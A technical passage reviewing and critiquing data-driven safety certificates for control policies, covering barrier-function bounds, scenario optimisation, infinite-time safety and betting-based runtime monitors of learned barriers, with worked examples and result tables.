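The margin depends on M_f and L_f, which describe the unknown dynamics and so must be known or estimated from data. The discrete-time method avoids this assumption. The Lipschitz constants that Rickard and colleagues estimated in their jet-engine comparison carry the same risk as the estimates of Salamati and colleagues.

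### Whether these methods still need an unsafe set

Both versions need the unsafe set and the starting set in advance. Training checks the sign of h on grid points in each set, and how far h may fall depends on its highest value on unsafe states. Without an unsafe set, a constant h would pass, as it does in PAS. The compression bound covers new runs but not the sign of h at unsafe states between grid points, so the grid also leaves a small gap.

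The compression theorem does not require an unsafe set. Pick-to-Learn accepts any yes-or-no property of a sample, such as "total cost at most α". For a fixed policy, however, the choice of barrier h does not affect a run's cost, so this property cannot guide the training of h. Costs alone are enough to bound the policy's failure rate, but to obtain a barrier region whose bound also applies to safety, the certifier must choose a property that connects the value of h along a run to whether that run was safe.

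## Inner and outer certificates, and training on the states between them

PAS gives a finished policy one barrier region and one failure bound. Prashant and Easwaran extend it so that the certificate also guides further training. They fit two barriers to the same runs, a strict inner one and a lenient outer one, and call the states between them "tentatively unsafe". They then train the policy again from initial states that led to tentatively unsafe ones.

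Each run has a label U instead of a cost, with U = 1 for a safe run and U = −1 for an unsafe one. Run labels can express harms that no single state shows, such as breaking an average speed limit. The experiments do not test such harms, because they use a set of unsafe states fixed at the start.

### Barriers in a compressed space

In the experiments the policy sees images, and a linear barrier with one weight per pixel would have thousands of parameters. Prashant and Easwaran therefore compress each image with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network turns an image into a mean and a standard deviation for each of a few numbers, then samples each number from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Its decoder network turns the numbers, called the code z, back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises code distributions that are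 far from a standard normal. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so nearby codes usually decode to similar images.

Both barriers are linear in the code:

h₁(z) = w₁·z + b₁ and h₂(z) = w₂·z + b₂

The inner region, where h₁ ≥ 0, should tolerate violations with probability up to ε₁, and the outer region, where h₂ ≥ 0, up to a larger ε₂. A tentatively unsafe state has h₁ < 0 and h₂ > 0. (The introduction of the paper swaps the two regions, which would leave no such states.)

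The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Safe starts.** Both barriers are zero or positive at every starting state.
- **Nested regions.** The inner region lies inside the outer one.
- **Same distribution.** For a given policy, the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment.

If a starting state turns out to be unsafe, Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing it from the starts used in training. The bound then no longer covers a deployed system that starts there. They call the third assumption trivial, although they cite differences between training and deployment as one reason for their method.

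Linear barriers make nesting hard to guarantee. Two flat boundaries cross unless they are parallel, and if they cross, part of the inner region lies outside the outer one. The method does not force the boundaries to be parallel. The nesting assumption can still hold for the recorded states if the boundaries cross far from them.

### The two optimisation problems

The formal goals are two conditional probabilities:

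P(h₁(z) > 0 | P(U < 0) > ε₁) < β

P(h₂(z) > 0 | P(U < 0) < ε₂) < β

The first condition is meant to keep h₁ from being positive where violations are too common. The second appears to have a sign error. As written, it keeps h₂ from being positive where violations are rare, so the outer region would exclude the safest states. Both conditions also have a problem because P(U < 0) is the policy's overall violation probability, a single number that does not vary with z. A useful condition would use the violation probability of runs that start from the state being evaluated.

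To find the barriers, Prashant and Easwaran set up two problems:

- **Inner barrier.** Choose w₁ and b₁ to maximise the lowest value of h₁ among the successors of states in the inner region, subject to P(U < 0) < ε₁.
- **Outer barrier.** Choose w₂ and b₂ to minimise the highest value of h₂ among the successors of states in the outer region, subject to P(U < 0) > ε₂.

With N sampled runs, the first constraint becomes "every run is safe" and the second becomes "every run is unsafe". The solver may then discard k₁ runs in the first problem and k₂ in the second.

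Neither constraint contains the barrier's parameters, whereas the constraint in PAS at least involved the cost inside the region. A run's label here does not depend on w or b, so no barrier can satisfy the inner constraint for an unsafe run. Campi and Garatti's theorem requires every finite set of constraints to have a solution, so it does not apply to a policy that sometimes fails. As with PAS, the count of unsafe runs still bounds the policy's failure rate.

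### Fitting the barriers

The algorithm fits the inner barrier much as PAS does, but on codes. It sets aside the k₁ unsafe runs and grows the region from the encoded starting states. The printed version differs from PAS in two ways: each update raises h₁ at the successor where it is highest, not lowest, and the updates continue until h₁ converges.

For the outer barrier, the algorithm starts with a region covering almost the whole compressed space. It sets aside the k₂ safe runs and shrinks the region instead of growing it.

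The printed update rule for h₁ contradicts the optimisation problem, which requires raising the lowest value. If a one-number code z replaces the state in the earlier PAS example, then h₁(z) = 0.5 − z and a successor at 0.6 has h₁ = −0.1. Updating at 0.6 closed the exit in that example. If another successor lies at −2, where h₁ is 2.5, the printed rule updates at −2 instead. With the same step size of 0.1, this update changes h₁ to 0.6 − 1.2z and lowers h₁(0.6) to −0.12. Further rounds make the function steeper, but the edge of the region stays at 0.5.

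The printed loop also never converges at a constant step size, because every round adds the same amount to b₁. PAS has neither problem, so the loop's update rule may be a misprint.

Run labels can also break the nesting. The inner region grows to include the states of safe runs, while the outer region shrinks to exclude those of unsafe runs. In the earlier example of three cars, every state of the speeding car also occurs in a legal run, so those states can end up inside the inner region and outside the outer one.

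### Choosing where to train

The second training phase uses the recorded states with h₁ < 0 and h₂ > 0. For each one, the algorithm samples other codes within 0.05 of its code and decodes them all into images. It then looks for recorded runs that pass through the decoded states, collects the initial states of those runs, and continues training from initial states drawn uniformly from this collection.

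A decoded image will almost never match a recorded one exactly, so the search needs a tolerance, which the printed algorithm lacks. A simpler version would take the start of the run that contained the tentatively unsafe state, without using the decoder.

Prashant and Easwaran also describe a method in which an expert places the agent directly in the decoded state. This takes fewer runs but requires a simulator that can start from any state. They say they report results for both methods, but their table has only one row for their own work.

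### Results on Ant and CartPole

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole is a cart with a pole. Prashant and Easwaran trained a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes, computed the pair (ε₁, ε₂) from N = 1,000 runs with β = 0.001, and then trained it for another 100,000 episodes with either their own method or a rival one. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second training phase | Ant: ε₁, ε₂ | Ant: reward | CartPole: ε₁, ε₂ | CartPole: reward |
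|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the first phase) | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Starts leading to tentatively unsafe states | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21, 0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO with extra random actions | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.83 |
| PPO with noise in the transitions | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.62 |
| CoDE (generated environments) | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.97 |
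| Genetic curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.95 |

The new method has the lowest ε₂ and the smallest gap between ε₁ and ε₂ on both tasks, but it does not have the lowest ε₁ on either. Its rewards are within 0.02 of the best. Prashant and Easwaran judge the guarantees by the gap, but a small gap does not make a policy safe. For example, a policy with the pair (0.80, 0.81) would have a gap of only 0.01.

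The figures are means over several seeds, without the standard deviations that Singh and Easwaran gave for PAS. This omission matters most for close comparisons, such as the gaps of 0.05 and 0.09 for the two best methods on CartPole. It also makes it hard to interpret the rise in ε₁ from 0.11 to 0.20 when PPO simply continued on Ant. The policy may have earned more reward by taking more risks, or a few bad seeds may have raised the mean.

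The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that retrains the policy from the initial states of runs already labelled unsafe. Without it, we cannot tell whether the barriers and the VAE contributed to the improvement or whether training from difficult initial states was enough.

### A formula that can return zero

Prashant and Easwaran calculate ε from

ε = (1/N) × [k + m − 1 + √(2kL + 2(m−1)L)],

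where L = ln(1/β), k is the number of violated constraints and m the number of barrier parameters. With m = 1 and k = 0, every term in the bracket is zero. The formula then gives ε = 0 for any N and any β, so a single clean run would prove that a policy never fails.

The theorem rules this out. For m = 1 and k = 0, it requires (1−ε)ᴺ ≤ β, but at ε = 0 the left-hand side is 1. For the theorem, the paper cites a tutorial by Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2008), *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, which covers only the case without discarded samples but gives the same inequality for m = 1.

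In an extended abstract of the same work, Prashant and Easwaran credit the formula partly to PAS. But the PAS formula contains an L outside the square root and an L² inside it, and both have disappeared. If we restore them and write n for k + m − 1, we get

ε = (1/N) × [n + L + √(L² + 2nL)].

This makes little difference at the reported values. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, L is 6.91, and ε₁ = 0.11 corresponds to n of about 77, for which the restored formula gives 0.118. The correction is also between 0.007 and 0.008 for every other value in the table. If all 77 are unsafe runs, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.106, so 0.11 is a valid bound on the policy's failure rate.

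The omission matters more for very safe policies. A barrier on a code with one number has m = 2. After 1,000 clean runs, the printed formula gives 0.0047, about half the 0.0092 that the theorem supports.

A longer code causes a larger error, and restoring the two terms does not fix it. If the code has 32 numbers, m is 33 and only 45 of the 77 are unsafe runs. The theorem's factor for discarded runs then raises the ceiling from 0.11 to about 0.19. Even that figure would hold only if the problem met the theorem's conditions.

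### What the second figure means

The outer problem requires every run to be unsafe, so the runs that violate its constraint are the safe ones. Every run is either safe or unsafe, which means k₁ + k₂ = N. The formula never gives less than k/N, so ε₁ + ε₂ must be at least 1. But the reported pairs for the new method add to 0.52 and 0.27 on Ant and 0.69 and 0.25 on CartPole. Taken literally, the first pair would mean that at most 11% of runs are unsafe and at most 41% are safe, which is impossible.

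Elsewhere Prashant and Easwaran treat the pair as lower and upper limits on the policy's violation probability, and for CartPole they plot the limits against the actual value. This reading does not fit either, because the formula gives an upper limit on the probability of whatever outcome is counted. If k₁ is the number of unsafe runs, ε₁ cannot be a lower limit on violations. Applying the formula to the safe runs and subtracting the result from 1 would give a lower limit.

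The widths are also wrong for such an interval. If 122 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, the exact binomial limits, with an error probability of 0.001 on each side, are about 0.092 and 0.157. The final CartPole interval, from 0.10 to 0.15, is narrower than this, even allowing for rounding. The intervals before retraining are 0.30 and 0.27 wide, but exact limits from 1,000 runs are never more than about 0.10 apart.

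The reported ε₂ and the gap therefore have no clear probabilistic meaning. The inner and outer barriers may still be a useful heuristic for choosing starting states for training, since this doesn't require a guarantee.

### A retrained policy needs new runs

The second phase changes the policy, which changes the distribution of runs. The old runs came from the old policy, so the number of failures among them does not bound the new policy's failure rate.

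Retesting the new policy from the old starts does not help, because training used them. In an extreme case, the policy could learn to succeed from each of the 1,000 recorded starts and fail everywhere else. The retest would show no failures, and the binomial calculation would give a ceiling of 0.0069 on the failure probability, even though the policy almost always fails.

The certifier therefore has to hold the new policy fixed and draw fresh runs from the original starting distribution. Prashant and Easwaran say they recompute the bounds after the second phase, but they don't say whether the runs they used started from the original distribution or from the selected states. Runs from the selected states would give a bound for those starting states only. A developer who plans up to ten rounds of retraining and certification, and will stop at the first good result, should also divide β by ten.

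An old bound can carry over if the policy changes very little. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, consider a new policy that makes no action more than r times as likely as the old policy did, in any state. In the product that gives a run's probability, only the action probabilities change, each by a factor of at most r, so over T steps no run becomes more than rᵀ times as likely. Adding up the unsafe runs gives

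ε_new ≤ ε_old × rᵀ.

In their navigation experiment, ε_old was 0.009 and T was 21. The bound reaches 0.1 at r = 1.12 and becomes useless at about r = 1.25. Over that range, ceilings computed from 1,000 fresh runs of the new policies stayed at around 0.025. For runs of 1,000 steps, the bound would more than double if r exceeded 1.0007. Fresh runs are the better choice wherever a simulator can supply them, but Cloete and colleagues also want a bound before the new policy runs at all.

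### What a straight boundary means for real states

A boundary that is flat in the compressed space can be curved, or consist of several pieces, in the original state space. Suppose an encoder maps the state x of the running example to z = x². The linear barrier 2.25 − z then gives the region from −1.5 to 1.5, which no linear function of x can produce. This removes one weakness of PAS, whose barrier for the cart could not exclude both ends of the track while keeping the middle.

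A different encoder could make the task impossible. With z = (x − 1)², the safe state −0.1 and the unsafe state 2.1 both have the code 1.21, so every barrier on z has the same value at both. A VAE learns to reproduce pixels, so its code may omit a gap between a car and a wall if the gap takes up very few of them. A single image of a cart and pole also looks the same whether the pole is falling to the left or to the right, so no barrier on the code can separate those two states unless the observation includes several images.

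The encoder is also random, so the same image can fall on either side of the boundary. If the mean value of h₁ for an image is one standard deviation above zero, the encoder will place the image outside the inner region in about 16% of draws. Using only the mean code would keep each image on one side.

Further training can make the codes less reliable. Prashant and Easwaran update the VAE after each episode of the first phase, but the retrained policy may still reach states that the VAE has never encoded. The certifier should fix the encoder before drawing the runs for the new certificate, because otherwise the encoder's weights also depend on those runs and m no longer counts everything that was fitted.

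Conversely, a point between the two boundaries need not correspond to any real state. For example, a code halfway between those for a cart on the left and a cart on the right may decode to an image of two faint carts, and no simulator can start a run from that image.

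## How long a certificate holds, and when conditions change

A bound computed from sampled runs applies to new runs of the same length under the same conditions. Deployed systems often run for much longer, and their surroundings change.

### Why finite data do not bound an endless run

Suppose the limit in the running example is 1 instead of 2. The system takes roughly 25,000 steps on average to pass 1 for the first time, so a thousand 20-step runs will more likely than not all stay within the limit. If they do, the certifier reports with 99% confidence that at most 0.46% of 20-step runs fail. This bound is correct, but every run eventually fails if it continues long enough.

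Splitting a long run into 20-step pieces doesn't extend the certificate, because only the first piece starts from the distribution that the certifier sampled. Even when a guarantee applies at every step, the risk accumulates. A system with a 99.99% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes this accumulation for systems with unbounded noise. To address it, the paper's controllers constrain the long-term probability of safety, not just safety at the next step.

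In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) explain that, for systems with finitely many states, black-box runs are enough for a claim about the first thousand steps, but a claim about an endless run also needs some information about the system. In their example, a run ends up alternating between two states. If one of them has a rare exit to a third state, the run will eventually take it, and the probability of ever reaching the third state rises from 0.5 to 1. The exit could be arbitrarily rare, so no number of observations rules it out.

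A lower limit on the probability of every possible transition solves the problem. If that limit is 0.01 and an exit exists, the chance of missing it in 500 visits to each state is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) mentions two alternatives to such a limit, knowing the full model and knowing which transitions exist. Counting visits doesn't work in the running example because the state varies continuously and practically never repeats.

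### When a system can stay safe forever

In their paper on infinite-time safety, Wu and colleagues prove a theorem for continuous states. It concerns robust invariant sets, which are regions that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The next state is a known, continuous function of the current state and the disturbance.
- The safe set is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
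- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which may be unknown.
- The set of possible disturbances is known and compact, and the distribution has full support on it. This means that disturbances close to any member of the set have positive probability.

Under these assumptions, some start stays safe forever with positive probability exactly when the safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set.

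One direction is immediate, since a run that starts in such a set never leaves it. The proof of the other direction uses V(x), the probability of staying safe forever from x:

1. Because the safe set is compact, V has a largest value there. Suppose it is positive.
2. V(x) is the average of V over the next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. Where V is largest, no next state can have a higher value, so almost all of them must have the same value.
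3. A run that starts where V is largest therefore stays among such states with probability 1.
4. Suppose some possible disturbance could still push the system out of this set. The set is closed and the dynamics are continuous, so all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. They have positive probability, which contradicts step 3.

The largest value of V is therefore either 0 or 1, so unless the system is certain to stay safe forever from at least one starting state, it is certain to fail eventually from every starting state.

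The running example has the robust invariant interval from −1.5 to 1.5 when the limit is 2, but has none when the limit is 1. If y were the largest state in a closed invariant set, a push of 0.3 would move the system to 0.8y + 0.3. This is above y whenever y is below 1.5, so y could not be the largest state. By the theorem, every run with a limit of 1 therefore fails eventually.

A positive chance of staying safe forever guarantees that a robust invariant set exists only if the safe set is bounded. For example, let x' = x + w, with w uniform on [−1, 2], and call x safe if it is at least 0. The state rises by 0.5 per step on average, so a run has a positive chance of staying safe forever. But enough consecutive values of w near −1 would take any state below 0, so no robust invariant set exists within the safe set.

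With the Gaussian push and a limit of 2, the running example takes more than 200 billion steps on average to fail. Its probability of staying safe forever is still zero, as it is with the uniform push and a limit of 1, but an engineer would treat the two systems very differently.

### A certificate in two parts

The theorem suggests a method: find a robust invariant set S, then show that runs from other states reach S safely.

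Wu and colleagues find S without using data. They search for a polynomial barrier that is valid for every possible disturbance, and S is its barrier region.

For the second part, they sample M disturbances and fit another function h, which must be zero or negative outside the safe set. At every safe state outside S, and for each sampled disturbance, it must satisfy

h(x') ≥ g × h(x),

where g is a fixed number above 1. Because h has a maximum H on the safe states outside S, it can't keep growing there. A run that starts with h ≥ b > 0 and always satisfies the condition must enter S within

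K = ⌊log(H/b)/log g⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With g = 1.5, H = 1 and b = 0.2, K is 4.

Scenario optimisation covers disturbances outside the sample. If h has m parameters and M is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m), then with confidence 1−β each step of a run satisfies the condition with probability at least 1−ε. The run therefore reaches S with probability at least (1−ε)ᴷ, where K counts only the steps needed to reach S, and then stays safe forever. With ε = 0.03, the guarantee is 97% for K = 1, 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15.

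In the first test, the distance r from the origin evolves as

r' = |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d| × r,

with d between −1 and 1, and r must stay at or below 1. A disturbance of d = 1 makes r grow whenever r² is above 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set covers only a tenth of the safe disc. But most disturbances are small, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Using 1,528 samples, the method certified 87% of the disc, though with a weak guarantee near the edge.

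Starting from r = 0.45, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever was 94%. The earlier finite-time method of Wu and colleagues covered almost the whole disc, but it guarantees safety for T steps with probability 0.97ᵀ, which is below 5% after 100 steps.

The table gives results for five of the nine test systems, as percentages of the safe set. The worst-case method requires the condition on h to hold for every possible disturbance, not just the sampled ones.

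| System | Invariant set | Worst-case method | Safe forever with at least 80% | Safe forever with at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (first test) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 42.8 | 74.2 |
| Predator and prey | 66.9 | 78.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Oscillator | 29.9 | 29.9 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Jet engine | 65.0 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Six variables | 6.5 | 6.5 | 19.1 | 72.5 |

The method doesn't need the largest possible S. In a separate predator-prey test, shrinking S from 65.6% to 11.6% of the safe set reduced the largest certified region only from 93.7% to 89.1%.

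The guarantees can be very loose. In the disc test, a system at r = 1 leaves in the next step only if d exceeds about 0.36, which has a probability of about one in ten million. The certificate can't guarantee more than 97% at any state outside S, because 1,528 samples do not support a smaller ε. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 45,800 samples. The computation took 21 seconds with 306 samples and 179 seconds with 1,528.

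### When the dynamics are unknown too

Neither part can be justified with only a black-box simulator. The theorem requires a region with an exit probability of exactly zero, but samples with no exits can only give a positive upper bound on that probability. If the certifier knew only that each step leaves S with probability at most ε, the guaranteed probability of staying in S for T steps would be (1−ε)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. The halving example showed that a one-step guarantee with an exempt share is no better.

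The second part inserts each sampled disturbance into the equations at every state. A black-box simulator returns the next state but not the disturbance that produced it. If the certifier can fix the simulator's random seed, it can replay the same disturbance from other states, but only from finitely many.

A guarantee with no time limit for unknown dynamics therefore needs another assumption. The regression on k in the running example relied on linearity and a known limit on the push. A correct Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise could also work. In either case, the guarantee ends if any of its assumptions stops being true.

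### How a change in the noise breaks a certificate

*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) distinguishes two ways the assumed noise can be wrong. Disturbances outside the assumed set affect infinite-time safety, while wrong probabilities for disturbances within the set affect probabilistic guarantees.

In the running example, the barrier h = 1.5 − |x| stays valid for any distribution of pushes between −0.3 and 0.3, even if every push is 0.3. But if the pushes come to range from −0.45 to 0.45, the smallest invariant interval grows to run from −2.25 to 2.25. Because the limit is 2, every run will eventually fail. The certificate was correct when it was issued, and no data from before the change could have revealed the problem.

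A stochastic barrier can fail even without any such danger. With B = x²/4, the certified probability of exit within 20 steps from x = 0.2 was at most 0.16. If the variance of the push doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the allowed growth c must double to 0.015, and the bound rises to 0.31. The certificate then no longer supports the bound of 0.16, though that bound may still be true, since exits within 20 steps remain extremely rare.

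A violation bound from whole runs seldom holds after the noise changes. If the change makes no push more than r times as likely, a bound of ε × rᵀ applies, as it does for a slightly changed policy. But even a small widening of the range of pushes, such as from 0.3 to 0.31, makes some previously impossible pushes possible, so no finite r exists.

One remedy is to certify the system in advance for a family of distributions. The safety filter in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) provides probabilistic certificates of this kind. Someone has to choose the family, and a larger family makes the filter more cautious. Another remedy is to monitor the deployed system for evidence that the certificate no longer holds.

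### Betting against a certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a stochastic barrier B while the system runs. It uses the version with c = 0, in which B must not rise on average. A single rise doesn't prove that this condition is violated, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

It does so by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a capital of M = 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ ≥ 0, using only what it has seen so far, and after the step it multiplies M by

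1 + λ × (B(x') − B(x)).

Since B cannot fall below zero, keeping λ at or below 1/B(x) keeps M from going negative. If B is 0.2 and λ is 2, a rise in B to 0.25 multiplies M by 1.1, and a fall to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.9. Thirty-two consecutive gains of 10% would raise M from 1 to above 20.

The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/q, where q is the tolerated probability of a false alarm; for q = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the certificate is valid, the expected change in B is zero or negative, so each factor has an expected value of at most 1. M is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/q is at most q. This bound covers all steps at once, so the operator can check the capital continuously. Statisticians call a process like M an e-process because its expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, no matter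 when the observer decides to stop. The bound holds without knowledge of the equations of motion or independence between states, provided the stake is fixed before the next state is known.

The stakes affect only how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate. The simplest stake, λ = 1/B(x), makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. Cao and colleagues instead set λ to the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. If the sum of changes is negative, the stake is zero, so the monitor loses no capital while the system behaves as certified.

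The threshold can also vary over a run of fixed length. In the default setting for q = 0.05, it starts at about 55 times its final value of 20, which suppresses alarms from brief early fluctuations and keeps the false-alarm bound at 5%. An "impatient" version starts at about 7 and rises to 20. It reacts sooner, but the bound on false alarms over 400 steps rises to 13.6%.

All these bounds apply to a single run, because the capital resets to 1 at the start of each run. To limit the total false-alarm probability over many runs, the operator can divide q among them, which raises every threshold.

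### Tests on valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues simulated a thousand runs of 400 steps from each of a thousand starts. One valid certificate was B = x² for the system x' = (0.5 + 1.5w)x(1 − x²), with w uniform on [−1, 1]. The square of 0.5 + 1.5w averages 1, so the expected value of B after a step is x²(1 − x²)², which is at most x² for x between −1 and 1.

The other valid certificate was a polynomial for an oscillator with two variables. A random push in one direction was added from step 100 onwards to invalidate it. At one state where B was 0.1986, its expected value after one step was then 0.2032, which proves that the certificate had become invalid. The last certificate, a neural network, was invalid from the start.

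The table gives the results for the constant threshold of 20.

| System | Certificate | Starts with alarms in over 5% of runs | Highest alarm rate from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Valid | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with added push | Invalid | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Neural-network barrier | Invalid | 79.0% | 96.3% |

With the simple stake 1/B(x), the alarm rate on the valid certificates also stayed within the 5% limit, with a highest rate of 4.8%. On the invalid ones, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for only 18% and 24% of the starting points.

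These shares make detection look more reliable than it is on any single run. With the default threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in only 47.3% of all runs of the oscillator with the added push and 46.7% of runs with the neural-network barrier, although the certificate was invalid in both cases.

The alarms for the oscillator with the added push were correct because the certificate was invalid, but none of the million runs left the safe set. With the neural-network barrier, 42.9% of runs became unsafe, and stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. The alarm came too late or not at all in about half of the unsafe runs.

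### A robot arm with injected faults

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π₀.₅, a vision-language-action policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the policy had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A state counted as unsafe if the arm was outside a fixed box around the workspace.

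The barrier for each task was a neural network trained on 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states. Its inputs were 134 physical quantities from the simulator, such as joint angles and object positions, not the camera images. Nobody had proved these barriers valid, so the false-alarm bound didn't strictly apply even before a fault.

The researchers then rotated the policy's horizontal movement commands or applied a constant force to the hand. In one case they combined a rotation with a "dead zone", in which small commands had no effect. They used the impatient threshold with q = 0.1. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the brakes. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

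| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, with dead zone | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Force of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Force of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |

Over the 180 faulty runs, the stop reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19. When an alarm preceded an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Most of the remaining failures were fast. On some tasks the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The constant threshold would have left 40 unsafe runs, and the patient threshold 65.

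The monitor raised alarms in 137 faulty runs, although only 83 would have become unsafe. With the force of 10 newtons, no run left the box, but half the runs triggered the stop, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. An alarm means that B has risen more than is plausible under the certificate, not necessarily that an accident is near. Conversely, accidents can happen without an alarm, because a valid certificate with a 16% exit bound allows some.

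Evaluating the barrier and updating the capital took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between commands, so the monitor can run continuously. The alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Locking the brakes works for a robot arm on a table, but not for a drone in flight.

Cao and colleagues also used data from extra runs to correct the policy's commands for each fault. The number of completed tasks rose from 12 to 101, and only one run became unsafe.

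### Violations that the monitor misses

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar betting monitor. It subtracts any growth the certificate allows, so it also works for barriers with c above zero, and its false-alarm bound covers an unlimited number of steps. It divides its capital among several betting strategies, some of which give more weight to recent steps or to earlier visits to nearby states.

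In one test, weakening a standard linear controller by 5% violated the certificate at every step, but each of the three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20%, all three detected the violation in every run, after a median of roughly 1,300 to 2,300 steps.

Small violations are slow to detect because random changes in B hide them. Giacobbe and colleagues express each rise beyond the allowed growth as a fraction of the largest possible loss on the bet. If this fraction averages at least s at every step and never exceeds 1, a well-chosen constant stake raises an alarm within

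(8/s²) × ln(1/(q × u))

steps with probability at least 1−u, provided that all the capital follows this strategy. For q = 0.05 and u = 0.1, a value of s = 0.038, close to that of the 20% test, gives about 29,000 steps. The 5% test had a quarter of that value, which gives about 465,000. The formula is cautious, as the observed delays show, but it explains why halving a violation can quadruple the time needed to find it.

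Averaging over a run can also hide violations in a small part of the state space. In a model of a heated building that lost 8% of its heating, the certificate failed at about a quarter of the visited states but still held on average along each run. The monitor that weighted all past steps equally missed the violation in all 50 runs, while the one that gave more weight to nearby states detected it every time, after a median of 3,043 steps.

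No betting strategy can detect a violation in states that the system does not visit. In the running example, suppose again that the policy pushes the wrong way beyond |x| = 1.2. At x = 1.5, the expected value of B = x²/4 rises from 0.56 to about 0.81 in one step, far more than the certificate allows. But the system passes 1.2 only about once in tens of millions of steps, and until then its behaviour gives no evidence of the fault.

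Once the system passes 1.2, B is at least 0.36, and Cao and colleagues set it to 1 outside the safe set. If the system then moves straight out of the safe set, the capital can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8, by the time it has left. If the capital was near 1 when the system reached the faulty region, it ends far below the threshold of 20, and the system fails without an alarm.
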